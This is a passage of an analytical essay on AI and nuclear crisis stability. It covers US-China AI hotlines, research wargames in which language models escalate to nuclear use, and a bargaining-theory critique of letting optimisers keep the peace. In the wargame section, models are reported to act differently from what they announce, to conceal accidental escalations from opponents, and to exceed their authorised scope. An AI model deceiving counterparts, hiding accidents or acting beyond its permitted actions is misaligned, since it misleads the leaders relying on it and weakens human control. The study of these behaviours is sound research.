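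The United States and China also have to decide what counts as an AI incident. The Tribune's *AI rules cannot be a US-China duopoly*, an Indian opinion article, points out that the hotline between Washington and Moscow, which opened in 1963, worked because both sides knew what a nuclear incident looked like. The United States and China have no shared definition of an AI incident. Triolo told VOA that each government would first need to require its own companies to report serious incidents, and that the two would then have to agree how serious an incident must be before they tell each other. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution added that word of an incident affecting nuclear command should quickly reach both leaders.

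Even when two governments have a crisis channel, one may refuse to use it. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States, the Pentagon asked for a call between the two defence ministers, and China declined. A government may refuse a call to show anger, and it is most likely to be angry when a call would be useful.

By November 2026 the plan had moved forward a little. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state news agency Sputnik, reported a speech in which the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the dialogue had begun and the two countries were establishing the direct channel. He also expected them to share methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command. Trump and Xi differed on wider rules when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November. EconoTimes' *Trump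 Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reported that Trump opposed global regulation of AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety and keep the technology under human control.

The meeting was friendly, but The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* described new friction over American restrictions on advanced AI chips. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, told a panel that the modest results of the September summit might already be close to the most the relationship would allow. He still thought talks could help both governments understand the risks. That would be useful even if nobody ever used the channel, because officials who have discussed how an AI agent can go wrong are more likely, on finding one in their own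 network, to consider that it may have got there by accident. The arrangement does not include Russia, whose signals Zatsepina fears machines will misread.

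## How language models behave in simulated nuclear crises

In RAND's wargame, the machines behaved as the designers imagined such machines would. Since 2024, researchers have also run wargames in which real AI models make the decisions. These are large language models (LLMs), the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and they learn from vast amounts of text how to continue a passage plausibly. Armed forces already use LLMs for analysis and planning, although nobody designed them to run a nuclear crisis.

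### How a model wargame works

A researcher writes a prompt, the text that the model receives, which assigns the model a state to lead or advise, describes the crisis and each side's forces, and lists the available actions. The model replies with a choice and usually with reasons. A single-question test ends there, but in a longer game a program works out the consequences, such as lost territory, and adds them to the next prompt, until one side wins or the turns run out. A "threat" in such a game is only text from the model that the program counts as a threat.

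Researchers measure escalation by either scoring each action or grouping actions into tiers. A diplomatic protest might score 3 and a limited nuclear strike 450. The scores rank the actions, but an action that scores 900 is not twice as bad as one that scores 450. Counting how often a model crosses a particular threshold is therefore more informative than averaging its scores.

Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues ran one of the first such simulations in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024). In each run, a single model played eight invented nations, which interacted for 14 turns. The researchers tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude 2, Llama-2-Chat and a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI had not yet trained to follow instructions or avoid harm. Most of the models escalated, often suddenly, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. That version of GPT-4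 was the most violent. Later researchers have tested newer models, set different models against each other, used real countries and asked the same question repeatedly.

### Payne's tournament

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) reports the best-known of the later experiments. Payne set OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash against each other. Each pair played six games and each model played one game against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

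The two rival states resemble the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Alpha has 1,944 nuclear warheads and better technology, while Beta has 347 warheads and a much larger army. Their leaders clearly resemble Kennedy and Khrushchev. The seven scenarios include a test of an alliance, a race for rare minerals, a rising power's challenge, fear of a first strike and a threat to a regime's survival.

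Each turn had three steps:

1. The model assessed the situation, its own abilities and the opponent's credibility.
2. It forecast the opponent's next action and stated its confidence.
3. It announced an intended action, which Payne calls a signal, and privately chose an actual one, which could be different.

Both sides chose at the same time from 30 actions, scored from −95 for complete surrender to 1,000 for a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and population. The models saw descriptions of the actions but not the scores. Whichever side chose the higher-scoring action generally gained territory, and a lead of five points won the game. Nuclear-level actions carried a 5% to 15% risk of an accident that raised them by one to three steps, and only the side that had the accident learned that the escalation was accidental.

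At least one side made nuclear threats or preparations in every game. In 20 of the 21 games (95%), at least one side crossed Payne's threshold for tactical nuclear use, meaning strikes on military targets short of all-out nuclear war. In 76% of the games, at least one side threatened strategic nuclear attack.

| Model | Games at or above "tactical use" (450) | Games at or above "strategic threat" (850) | Actions that matched signals | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline |
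|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 72% | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 50% | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 75% | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |

*Results from Payne's tournament. The wins leave out games that a model played against itself.*

No model chose any of the eight listed concessions. The mildest action any model took was to return to the starting positions, which made up 6.9% of choices. Opponents rarely backed down after nuclear threats and strikes. They de-escalated after 25% of nuclear-level actions and after a smaller share of actions at or above the tactical line (18% in the main text, 14% in an appendix). Payne told Axios, for *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026), that the models "are sanguine about crossing the nuclear threshold".

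The models also differed in how well their signals predicted their actions. At low levels of escalation, Claude's actions matched its signals 84% of the time, but at middle levels they went further than its signals 70% of the time. Gemini was unpredictable at every level. When GPT-5.2 played itself, the game ran for all 40 turns and neither side went beyond announcing that it was considering nuclear weapons. Claude's game against itself ended on turn 7, after one side threatened a strategic nuclear attack.

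Payne treats the gaps between signals and actions as evidence of deception, but each side saw the other's signal only after both had acted. A signal could therefore affect a side's reputation, but it could not warn or mislead the opponent about the action it accompanied. The target of a real threat, by contrast, hears it before deciding what to do.

Accidental escalation occurred in 18 of the 21 games. Payne had prompted the models to consider disclosing these accidents, but no model ever told its opponent that an escalation had been unintended. The proposed crisis hotlines would do little good if leaders took advice from a system that recommended not disclosing accidents.

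### What deadlines changed

Nine of the games had no deadline except the 40-turn limit. The other twelve had a stated deadline of 12 to 20 turns, after which the side with more territory won. GPT-5.2 crossed the tactical line in one of its six games without a deadline, counting its game against itself as two, and in all eight with one. In the race for minerals, it was behind on the last turn. It wrote that nuclear use was extremely dangerous but that the alternative was "certain strategic defeat", then chose a limited nuclear strike and won.

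The difference in GPT-5.2's wins could still be luck. If deadlines had no effect, a split at least as uneven as 0 of 4 and 6 of 8 would occur about 6% of the time. The change in its nuclear use is harder to attribute to chance, but the deadline may not have caused it, because the scenarios with deadlines also tended to have higher stakes. In one, the prompt warned that failing to strike first meant "certain destruction", and in another it said that "all options must be considered". Payne acknowledges that he cannot fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the rest of the scenario. That would require running the same scenario with and without a deadline.

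Payne suspects that GPT-5.2's restraint comes from reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and the developer trains it to give answers like the ones they preferred. If he is right, training sets a high threshold for violence, which enough pressure can overcome. GPT-5.2 never chose all-out nuclear war, but it reached that level twice when an accident escalated a lesser action. The only model to choose all-out war deliberately was Gemini, which did so once, on turn 4 of a first-strike scenario. A forum post, *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, takes its title from this count and questions how Payne's accident rule shaped the results. The ratio is based on only three cases, so it is weak evidence for anything except that the rule mattered.

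### What the 95% figure counts

An article in War on the Rocks called Payne's paper more carefully caveated than most of the headlines about it. Even so, the paper's 95% figure may be too high. Payne appears to count every action scored 450 or more as tactical nuclear use, but the actions scored 850 and 950 are threats and preparations, not strikes. By his account, such a threat came before any actual nuclear use three times. If these were three separate games in which nobody ever used a nuclear weapon, the figure would be 17 of 21, or 81%.

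The figure also counts a whole game if either side took such an action even once. Payne's appendix lists 28 actions at or above the tactical line that were followed by another turn. The models made about 650 choices. Even if both sides had also reached that line on the last turn of every game, the total would be 70, or about 11% of choices. Nuclear use was therefore fairly rare as a share of choices, even though it was common across games.

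The rules also rewarded escalation. Nuclear strikes wore down both sides' forces, but territory decided who won, and civilian deaths didn't count. Suppose a player who is losing on the last turn values a win at 1 and any loss at 0. A nuclear strike with a 10% chance of winning is better than certain defeat, even if it has a 20% chance of destroying both countries. If the player valued that destruction at −100, the strike would be worth about −20, and the player should accept defeat. A model that treated the exercise as a game to win would have had good reason to use nuclear weapons and no reason to make concessions.

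### The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark

Asking a model single questions makes it easier to change one thing at a time. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) asked eight American and Chinese models to recommend actions in 151 scenarios written by two experts in international relations. Of these scenarios, 76 concern escalation, 25 arms control, 25 responding to another state's nuclear programme, and 25 whether to acquire nuclear weapons.

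In each escalation scenario, the model chose between no escalation, a conventional threat, conventional force, a nuclear threat and nuclear use. In one scenario, conventional strikes have destroyed half of a state's nuclear arsenal. Jensen and colleagues varied which real country was making the decision, and in some versions they added details, for example that the state's survival was at stake and some officials favoured a nuclear strike. They asked every question five times, shuffling the options each time, and collected about 380,000 answers.

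The benchmark has no correct answers, so it measures tendencies. Its main escalation score is the share of answers in which a model chooses a nuclear threat or nuclear use. This ranged from 8% for Baidu's ERNIE to 23% for Zhipu AI's GLM, both Chinese models. Almost all of these answers were threats. Every model chose nuclear use in less than 2% of its answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never chose it.

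The choice of country affected the models' answers more than the added sentences did. On average, the models chose a nuclear option in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States. The added sentences clearly raised the rate for only three models, by four to eight percentage points. Jensen and colleagues do not call the difference between countries bias, because nuclear doctrines differ and some countries do threaten early nuclear use. But a planner who used such a model to play North Korea would see about three times as many nuclear threats and strikes as when it played the United States, and could not easily tell whether this reflected North Korean doctrine or the country's reputation in the training text.

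The models often changed their answers when asked the same question repeatedly. A model's five answers all agreed for only 43% of escalation questions, and for 24% they included both nuclear and non-nuclear options. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most consistent model on escalation, but it also chose nuclear use most often.

Models that showed restraint in a crisis did not always show it on other nuclear questions. Claude was among the least forceful models on escalation, but it declined to cooperate with arms control in 54% of answers, more often than five of the other seven models. All the models almost always advised against acquiring nuclear weapons.

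The multiple-choice format may have caused some of these results. When Jensen and colleagues repeated a sample of questions with "none of the above" added, the models chose it in 19% of escalation answers and more than half of arms-control answers. The alternatives the models gave on arms control all proposed conditional cooperation, so the original questions probably made them look more opposed to arms control than they were.

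### One model, very different results

Payne, like Jensen and colleagues, found that models differ, that the situation described in the prompt changes their behaviour, and that models threaten all-out nuclear war far more readily than they choose it. Their results on nuclear use seem to conflict, since it occurred in almost every game Payne ran but in under 2% of the answers Jensen and colleagues collected. Part of this gap comes from counting games in one study and answers in the other. Payne's games averaged about 31 choices. If a model recommended nuclear use in 2% of its answers, and each answer were independent, the chance of at least one such recommendation in 31 answers would be 47%. A recommendation that is rare in individual answers could therefore be fairly likely to appear at some point in a long crisis.

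This cannot explain the results for GPT-5.2, which was tested in both studies. It was also tested in a third, *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026), which gave nine models the last round of what the prompt called an academic game. Each model advised the only state with nuclear weapons, whose leaders expected victory. Launching would guarantee a win without retaliation. In one version, the state was already certain to win without launching.

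| Study | What GPT-5.2 faced | How often it chose nuclear use |
|---|---|---|
| Jensen and colleagues | Single questions about real nuclear states | Under 0.01% of answers |
| Payne, no deadline | Long games against a nuclear rival | 1 of 6 games |
| Payne, with a deadline | Shorter games, usually with higher stakes | 8 of 8 games |
| Touchent | A defenceless rival and an instruction to win | 100% of answers in English |

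*Payne's figures use his line for tactical use, which also takes in some threats.*

It makes little sense to ask how willing GPT-5.2 is to use nuclear weapons without specifying the prompt. Even the language of the prompt can affect a model's decision. In Touchent's version where victory was already certain, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40% of runs in English and none in Japanese. When Touchent kept the prompt in English but specified the language of reasoning, the model launched in 93% of runs when told to reason in English and 37% when told to reason in Japanese.

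Touchent suggests that Japanese text associates nuclear weapons more strongly with their victims. The model's reasoning in Japanese did mention millions of lives and moral cost, which were not in the prompt. But Touchent's explanation is a guess about training data that outsiders cannot inspect, and five of the nine models launched in most runs whatever the language. The jump from 40% to 93% may be more worrying for anyone who wants reliable advice, because it followed a single instruction to reason in the language the model was already using.

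### Do models escalate more than people?

None of these three studies had human players. The best direct comparison between models and people is an older study, *Human vs. Machine* (2024). Lamparth, Corso and colleagues had more than 200 national security experts play through a fictional crisis between the United States and China in teams, and gave the same crisis to versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The game had no nuclear options. The models and the experts agreed to a considerable extent, but the models' responses could be "more aggressive and significantly affected by changes in the scenario". Payne's summary, that the models were significantly more aggressive than people, is stronger than the original wording.

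The same study gives a reason not to use models as substitutes for particular leaders. Telling the models that the players were pacifists or aggressive sociopaths did not significantly change the simulated decisions. Payne's models reacted strongly to each other's records, so newer models may be better at this, but he did not test them against people.

It is fairer to compare Payne's models with people in wargames, where no lives are at stake either, than with real leaders, who have fought no nuclear war since 1945 and so make the models look reckless. Reid Pauly studied records of American wargames from the Cold War and found that senior officials were usually reluctant to use nuclear weapons. But according to the strategist Paul Bracken, a 1983 American wargame called Proud Prophet ended in an all-out nuclear exchange.

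Having experts play Payne's scenarios under his rules could settle much of the question of whether the models escalate more than people. If the experts also used nuclear weapons in most games, the rules would be largely responsible for the models' use of them. If the experts made concessions where the models never did, the evidence that the models escalate more would be much stronger. At present, there is some evidence that older models were more aggressive than experts in a conventional crisis, but almost none about how current models compare with people in a nuclear one.

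### From a game to a government

The models were trained on many texts about nuclear crises, including strategic theory, histories of the Cold War and films in which the crisis leads to war. A prompt about a young president and a boastful premier may lead a model to continue a familiar story. Payne replies that each model played both sides and kept its own style, and that the three behaved very differently with the same material. This shows that the Cold War setting did not determine the results, but it does not show that any model treated the crisis as it would a real one. Touchent presented the decision as a game partly because several models refused to answer direct questions about using nuclear weapons.

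A model has nothing at stake in a war, whether it is playing a simulation or advising a real government. The simulation resembles actual use in this respect, so the lack of consequences is a weaker objection here than it is for surveys of people, who would have a great deal to lose in a real war. The human leader would bear the consequences, though, and could reject the model's advice.

The results also become outdated quickly. Payne expected newer versions to replace his models soon, and Jensen's team and Touchent were already testing two successors to the Claude model he had used. Developers can change a model's behaviour by training it differently, so these percentages should not be applied to later versions. The general findings have lasted better. Models escalated in some settings in both 2024 and 2026, and their choices still depended heavily on the prompt.

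Some researchers think better simulations could help governments plan. In RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, Leo Keay argues that the King's College results offer limited insight into real escalation. He gives models military doctrine, historical cases and lessons from wargames, and runs scenarios such as a war over Taiwan hundreds of times. In his simulations, nuclear use tends to begin when a state is about to lose a conventional war rather than when its survival is in doubt, and it usually stays limited. Keay says exercises with human players led him to the same conclusion about when nuclear use begins.

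That agreement is encouraging but not independent, because he had given the models lessons from human wargames. More runs would measure more precisely what a model tends to write, but would add no evidence about what a leader would do. Keay presents the simulations as a way to explore possible paths to war, not to predict which one will happen, and they are more useful for exploration. If a model suggests a path that planners have overlooked, they can judge for themselves whether it is plausible.

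### Why the tendencies could still matter

Payne writes that nobody proposes to let language models make nuclear decisions, but a similar model could still influence them. A staff officer might ask it to summarise intelligence, predict the enemy's next move or draft five options for the president. Jensen and colleagues fear that nuclear threats may come to seem more normal if they appear among the options more often than they otherwise would. The president would still choose, but from a list the model had helped to write, and automation bias could make the option it recommended harder to reject.

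Inconsistent advice could be as harmful as aggressive advice. Two officers who put the same question to the same model might get different recommendations, one for a nuclear threat and the other for a conventional one, and each could go into a meeting believing that the AI supported his position. Asking the question several times would reveal the disagreement, but it would not help if the model's advice was consistently bad or the prompt had already steered it towards force.

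The systems that governments use may behave differently from the ones in these experiments because they have their own instructions, documents and tools. Some of these could make a model more cautious, but the experiments give no reason to assume so, since changes as small as a deadline, a country's name or the language the model reasoned in sometimes made a large difference. A government would need to test the exact system it planned to use, with the questions its officers would ask, and repeat the tests whenever the developer updated the model.

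In the simulations, a model could only pick actions from the researcher's list, but a machine-run system might act outside the options its owners had approved. Developers reported in 2026 that some AI agents had exceeded their authorised scope, so limiting the menu of actions may not be enough.

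## Whether peace can rest on optimisation instead of political judgement

Later systems may not share the weaknesses of the models in these wargames. A government might one day have a machine that forecasts wars better than any general staff and always gives the same advice from the same facts. Under the optimisation thesis, such machines could keep the peace by computing and choosing the least dangerous option, so countries would rely less on their leaders' judgement.

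### The thesis and its premises

The machines could be machine-run systems, or decision support that leaders nearly always follow. Either way, the thesis needs four premises:

1. Wars come largely from miscalculation.
2. Machines calculate better than leaders.
3. There is an agreed objective for the machines to optimise.
4. The machines still keep the peace when rival states optimise too.

Few people defend the whole thesis. Perhaps the best-known essay to come near it is *War and Peace in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), by Henry Kissinger (a former American secretary of state), Eric Schmidt (who had run Google) and Craig Mundie (a former senior executive at Microsoft). The essay describes AI as "immune to fear and favor" and says this makes a new objectivity possible in strategic decisions. But the three also want to preserve human subjectivity, which they consider essential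 for using force responsibly. They accept much of the thesis's second premise but do not draw its conclusion.

The idea that peace can rest on optimisation draws much of its appeal from how badly humans have made decisions about war. Even Renic (2026), who argues against relying on AI in decisions to go to war in *AI-optimized violence and the suffocation of moral and political wisdom*, calls the human record dismal. Governments have constantly overestimated their chances of victory and underestimated the cost, and some have gone to war out of revenge, fear or frustration. Experts do badly too. In February 2022 many in Russia and the West expected Russia to overwhelm Ukraine quickly. Paul (2026), in *Towards a better understanding of human bias in nuclear decision-making*, warns that mental shortcuts are especially dangerous in a nuclear crisis, when information is incomplete and the stakes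 are enormous.

Structural realists, who explain war and peace mainly by the distribution of power among states, can also argue that peace never depended chiefly on wise leaders. If Waltz was right that even a mediocre leader can see that a nuclear war is not worth fighting, a government might lose little by leaving that calculation to a machine. But if the calculation is that easy, the government would also gain little, except in cases where leaders would get it wrong and the machine would not.

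### Why states fight when both could gain from a deal

*Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) provides the most useful test of the claim about miscalculation. Fearon argues that because war destroys things both sides value, two states that could foresee how a war would end should prefer to agree on that outcome without fighting. A good explanation of a war therefore has to show what prevented such an agreement.

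Suppose states A and B dispute a territory worth 1 to each. A would win a war with probability 0.6, and each side would lose the equivalent of 0.1 of the territory by fighting, whoever won. War is then worth 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 to A and 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3 to B, so both prefer any split that gives A between 0.5 and 0.7 to war. Fearon calls this the bargaining range, and its width of 0.2 equals the two sides' combined losses from fighting.

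Miscalculation can eliminate the range of settlements that both sides would accept. If A believes its chance of winning is 0.8, it will insist on a share of at least 0.7. If B believes A's chance is only 0.4, it will concede at most 0.5. No split satisfies both, so they may fight even though both would regret it.

A forecast that both sides trusted would restore the range of deals that both would accept. It could be inexact, and even differ somewhat between them, because a deal is possible whenever their estimates are less than 0.2 apart. Even a badly wrong forecast could keep the peace for a while, though on unfair terms. If both sides believed A's chance of winning was 0.9, B would get at most 0.2 from a deal, which is less than it could actually expect from fighting.

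This is the strongest part of the case for optimisation, but it applies mainly to conventional war. When each side would lose a thousand times the value of what is in dispute by going to war, any split is better for both than fighting, however much they disagree about who would win.

Even in conventional disputes, it is hard for governments to agree on a forecast. Two fully rational governments with the same information should reach the same estimate, so if their estimates differ, either someone has reasoned badly or each side knows something the other does not. AI can correct bad reasoning, but it cannot easily supply facts that the enemy is hiding.

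Fearon's example is the war between Russia and Japan in 1904. Russian leaders were almost certain that they would win, and most European observers agreed. The Japanese chief of staff gave Japan a fifty-fifty chance if it attacked at once. Japan had much better intelligence about Russian forces, and it knew how far its own army had improved. It could not use this knowledge to negotiate a better deal, because the Russians had no reason to believe its claims of strength, and revealing its plan of attack would have ruined the plan. A forecasting program using only what the Russians knew would probably have predicted a Russian victory.

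In theory, the two governments could give their secrets to one trusted machine that published only the forecast. Each would have a reason to submit false information. In the example, if A's false information raised its forecast chance of winning by 0.1, the whole bargaining range would move 0.1 in A's favour. The machine would therefore need to inspect both armies. The forecast could also reveal secrets. If such a machine had forecast even odds in 1904, the Russians would have known that Japan was hiding something and might have sent more troops.

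Governments hide their willingness to fight as well as their strength. On 21 July 1914 the Russian foreign minister warned the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. German leaders took little notice. Three days earlier their foreign secretary had predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg". German leaders had reason to discount the warning, since Russia would have wanted to sound determined whether or not it meant to fight.

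This kind of uncertainty can make war a calculated risk. Suppose A knows that its chance of winning is 0.6 but does not know what a war would cost B. B will let A have up to 0.7 if that cost is 0.1, and up to 0.9 if it is 0.3. A can demand 0.7 and be sure of peace, or demand 0.9 and fight if B refuses. If A thinks there is a 60% chance that B's cost is high, and war is worth 0.5 to A, the larger demand is worth 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.74, which is better than 0.7.

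A machine that maximised A's expected gain would therefore accept a 40% risk of war without making any error. Better intelligence about B would reduce the risk, but as long as some uncertainty remains, a correct calculation can still favour an option that is not the least dangerous.

### When both sides know the odds

Two states can fight even when neither has any secrets. Suppose the territory will yield 1 a year for ten years, the winner of a war keeps everything the territory yields from then on, and each side loses 1 by fighting. A's chance of winning is 0.6 this year but will rise to 0.9 next year and stay there, and both sides know it.

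If B fights now, it can expect 0.4 × 10 − 1 = 3, while A can expect 5. Both would prefer a deal that gave A 6 and B 4 over the ten years, but A cannot bind itself to keep it. From next year, fighting would be worth 0.1 × 9 − 1 = −0.1 to B, so A could take everything and B would do better not to resist. The most A can reliably give B is this year's entire yield, which is worth 1. B attacks now because it can expect 3 from fighting.

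According to Fearon, a declining state in this position fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival is stronger, even if it does not expect the rival to attack later. He calls this a commitment problem. Powell (2006) connects it with large, rapid shifts in power, whatever their cause. The worry that progress towards superintelligent AI could provoke a preventive strike rests on the same reasoning.

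Better forecasting can make this problem worse. If B had wrongly expected A's chance to stay at 0.6, it would have had no reason to attack. Preventive wars may be common. Fearon cites the historian A. J. P. Taylor, who claimed that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as one. The claim is sweeping, but if it holds for even half of those wars, miscalculation explains far fewer of them than the optimisation thesis requires.

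AI might still help states keep their promises, most plausibly through monitoring. Suppose A promises not to build the forces that would raise its chance of winning to 0.9, and B's satellites catch it cheating when the chance has reached 0.65. With nine years' yield left, fighting is still worth 0.35 × 9 − 1 = 2.15 to B. A then has much less to gain from cheating, and B can wait. Monitoring works best when a state's growing strength comes from things that satellites can see, such as missile silos, and works badly when it comes from a larger economy or better software.

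It is harder to see how a machine could enforce a bargain by itself. Fearon compares the states to two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace but cannot trust each other without a sheriff. A program that ordered A to hand over B's share each year would have no more power over A than a treaty has, because A's army could ignore it or seize the computers. A bank in a neutral country could instead hold the 4 that A had promised and release it to B after a year if B had not attacked. AI could help check that B had kept the bargain, but the neutral country would be enforcing it.

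A machine could also look for bargains that diplomats had missed. Some disputes seem impossible to settle by dividing what is at stake, such as the quarrel over who should be king of Spain that led to war between France and Prussia in 1870. Fearon points out that the rival candidates could in principle have taken turns on the throne. A program might well have suggested this, but no government could have defended it at home, because a king for three years at a time would have offended so many ideas about monarchy.

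### Who decides what to optimise

In *Artificial Intelligence in War*, the economist Avi Goldfarb and the political scientist Jon Lindsay (2020) divide a decision into data, prediction, judgement and action. This helps separate what a machine can forecast from what people will accept. Prediction means filling in missing information, including information about the future. Judgement means deciding what each possible outcome is worth. A weather program can predict rain, but whether to take an umbrella also depends on how much someone minds getting wet.

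*Prediction and Judgment* (2022) argues that judgement becomes more valuable as prediction becomes easier, much as cheaper bread increases the demand for butter. It argues that machines should do best where data are plentiful and the goal is clear, as in military logistics. Strategy usually lacks both. If this argument is right, better machines will give political leaders more to decide.

An instruction to choose the least dangerous option leaves most of the judgement still to be made. A machine programmed only to minimise the chance of war would concede whatever the other side demanded, so any sensible objective also has to count concessions as a loss.

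Suppose a government can concede something worth 30, which leaves a 1% chance of war, or resist, which brings a 5% chance. If a war would mean a loss of 500, the expected loss is 35 from conceding and 25 from resisting, so the government should resist. If a war would mean a loss of 1,000, the expected losses are 40 and 50, so it should concede. The forecast chances of war are the same in both cases, so the better choice depends on how many lives the disputed thing is worth, which no data set contains.

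A judgement about what things were worth also helped end the Cuban missile crisis. On 27 October 1962 Robert Kennedy, the president's brother, privately told the Soviet ambassador that American missiles in Turkey would be gone within a few months, provided that Moscow kept the arrangement secret. Several of the president's advisers had opposed a trade because they thought it would betray an ally. President Kennedy decided that a few ageing missiles were not worth a war. If those advisers had set a machine's objectives beforehand, the objectives might have ruled out the trade.

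Language models have made Goldfarb and Lindsay's distinction a little harder to maintain, because anyone can now ask a machine what peace is worth and get a thoughtful answer. But Jensen and colleagues found that the answers varied when they repeated their questions. CSIS's *AI Biases in Critical Foreign Policy Decisions*, which tested models on 400 scenarios, also found that some were markedly more inclined to escalate than others. Even if a machine has no fear or grudges, its training may lead it to favour force. A government would have to choose which model's values to adopt, which would itself be a political judgement.

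Nearly everybody agrees that nuclear war would be a disaster, and defenders of optimisation can reply that this is the most important point. That agreement would be enough if nuclear war had only one alternative. But a crisis usually offers many ways to avoid war, and they differ in who gives way. Each side may agree that war is the worst outcome and still want the other to concede.

In *Scientific Man vs. Power Politics* (1946), Hans Morgenthau, one of the founders of the academic study of international relations in the United States, attacked the belief that experts can solve conflicts between nations the way engineers solve problems in building a bridge. He argued that reason can tell people how to get what they want, but they bring their interests and passions to it, and states often understand each other well and still want incompatible things. Because statesmen have to act without knowing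 the consequences, and often have only bad options, Morgenthau thought they needed wisdom and moral strength more than technical skill.

He later used disarmament as an example. At the conference that opened in Geneva in 1932, Germany demanded the right to be as well armed as France, and France wanted to stay ahead. Experts could count guns and aircraft, but no formula could give a ratio acceptable to both, because the ratio decided whether Germany could overturn the peace settlement of 1919, and the two countries disagreed about that settlement.

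Morgenthau's criticism can go too far. The United States and the Soviet Union later signed arms treaties full of technical counting rules, which mattered because neither side would have trusted a vaguer promise. Experts could work out these rules because both governments had already decided that they wanted a limit. Machines doing this work would probably depend on the same kind of political decision.

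Lindsay (2023) argues in *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* that successful commercial AI depends on stable institutions, which produce reliable data and settle what users want. Erik Brynjolfsson and Tom Mitchell set out eight conditions for automating a task, including large sets of examples, clear feedback and a world that does not change quickly. Lindsay finds that war meets almost none of them, because it is rare, each case has unusual features, and its aims shift as it goes on. Wars also break out where shared institutions are weakest, so AI meant to keep the peace would work best between states that were already fairly peaceful towards each other.

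Lindsay expected military AI to keep disappointing, as it had for fifty years, but armed forces have since found more uses for it than his tone suggested. Many are in intelligence analysis and planning, where he thought it more promising. His argument also allows for some exceptions between enemies, because even hostile states often share rules on particular matters.

The Indus Waters Treaty of 1960 divided six rivers between India and Pakistan and set up a commission of engineers to manage them. It survived the wars of 1965, 1971 and 1999. Sharing water is close to an ideal problem for optimisation, because there are decades of measurements and the aims are fairly clear. Yet India suspended the treaty in April 2025, after gunmen killed 26 people in Kashmir, because it had changed its mind about cooperating and not because the engineers had made a mistake.

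### When the rival optimises too

Two machines on opposite sides would not share an objective, even if the same company had built both, because each government would write its own machine's instructions. Each government would also have a reason to make those instructions tougher than what it really wanted.

In the first example, both sides preferred any split that gave A between 0.5 and 0.7 to war. If A instructs its machine to ignore the damage war would do to A, the machine will refuse anything below 0.6, which protects A from ending up with 0.5. If B protects itself in the same way, the only split both machines will accept gives A exactly 0.6. If A's machine then estimates A's chance of winning at 0.61 and B's machine estimates it at 0.59, there is no deal, and the two countries fight a war that neither government wanted.

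A government could change the instructions before it came to that, but it would not want to be the first to do so. Human negotiators also get tough instructions, but they can sometimes tell that the other side's instructions are tougher than its real position, and call home to ask for more room to negotiate.

The danger would be smaller if each side could run a copy of the other's machine. Each would then know what the other would accept, so neither would have to risk making an offer that the other might reject. But a state whose lowest acceptable share is public should expect to get little more than that. In the example, if B learned that A would accept 0.5, it would offer A only slightly more. A government that wanted a good bargain would therefore keep its machine secret, even though openness would make war less likely.

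A rival could also look for the machine's weaknesses. Goldfarb and Lindsay expect that if AI becomes good at solving a problem, a clever adversary will change the problem. The adversary might feed the machine false data, or move the conflict to a place the machine wasn't trained for. It might also attack the human judgement the machine relies on, by spreading disinformation or setting allies against each other. Goldfarb and Lindsay therefore think AI could make wars longer and less decisive.

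Very strong optimisers can have surprising weaknesses. In 2023 Kellin Pelrine, an American amateur, beat a version of the Go program KataGo in 14 of 15 games, although such programs play better than any human champion. He used a tactic that researchers had found by training another program to search for KataGo's weaknesses. A machine that managed crises would face opponents who, unlike Go players, would not have to follow fixed rules.

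Engineers can repair such faults once they know about them, but the computer scientist David Parnas doubted that they would get the chance in a nuclear war. In the 1980s he resigned from a panel advising on "Star Wars", President Reagan's plan for a largely automated missile defence. He wrote that military software becomes reliable because programmers fix it in the field, whereas a missile defence would have to work in a war lasting 30 to 90 minutes, against an enemy who could change its weapons and decoys on the day. Lindsay thinks the objection still holds, although Parnas was writing about an older kind of AI.

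### The sense of tragedy

Renic worries more about how optimisation could affect the people who use it. He thinks leaders need what he calls a tragic sensibility, which means accepting that foresight is limited, uncertainty never goes away and ambition is dangerous. A percentage presented with confidence could weaken that sensibility.

He tests the idea on a principle from the just war tradition, the body of thought about when and how war can be morally right. The principle is that a state should not start a war without a reasonable prospect of success. AI seems well suited to estimating that prospect, but the estimate depends on what counts as success. For Ukraine, success could mean recovering Crimea, recovering only the land lost since 2022, or surviving as an independent country. AI cannot estimate the chance of success until somebody has chosen between these aims.

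Wars depend partly on things that are hard to measure, including morale, the will to fight and luck. In February 2022, a program that compared the two armies' tanks, aircraft and budgets would probably have predicted, as the experts did, that Ukraine would soon lose. If the Ukrainian government had acted on that prediction, it might have surrendered, even though it was able to keep fighting for years.

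The American war in Vietnam shows how leaders can rely on numbers at the expense of judgement. Officials measured progress by counting enemy dead, but they underestimated how much North Vietnam and the Viet Cong were willing to endure and paid too little attention to the country's history and culture. In Renic's view, the United States needed more modest aims and more regard for the Vietnamese, and better computers would not have helped much.

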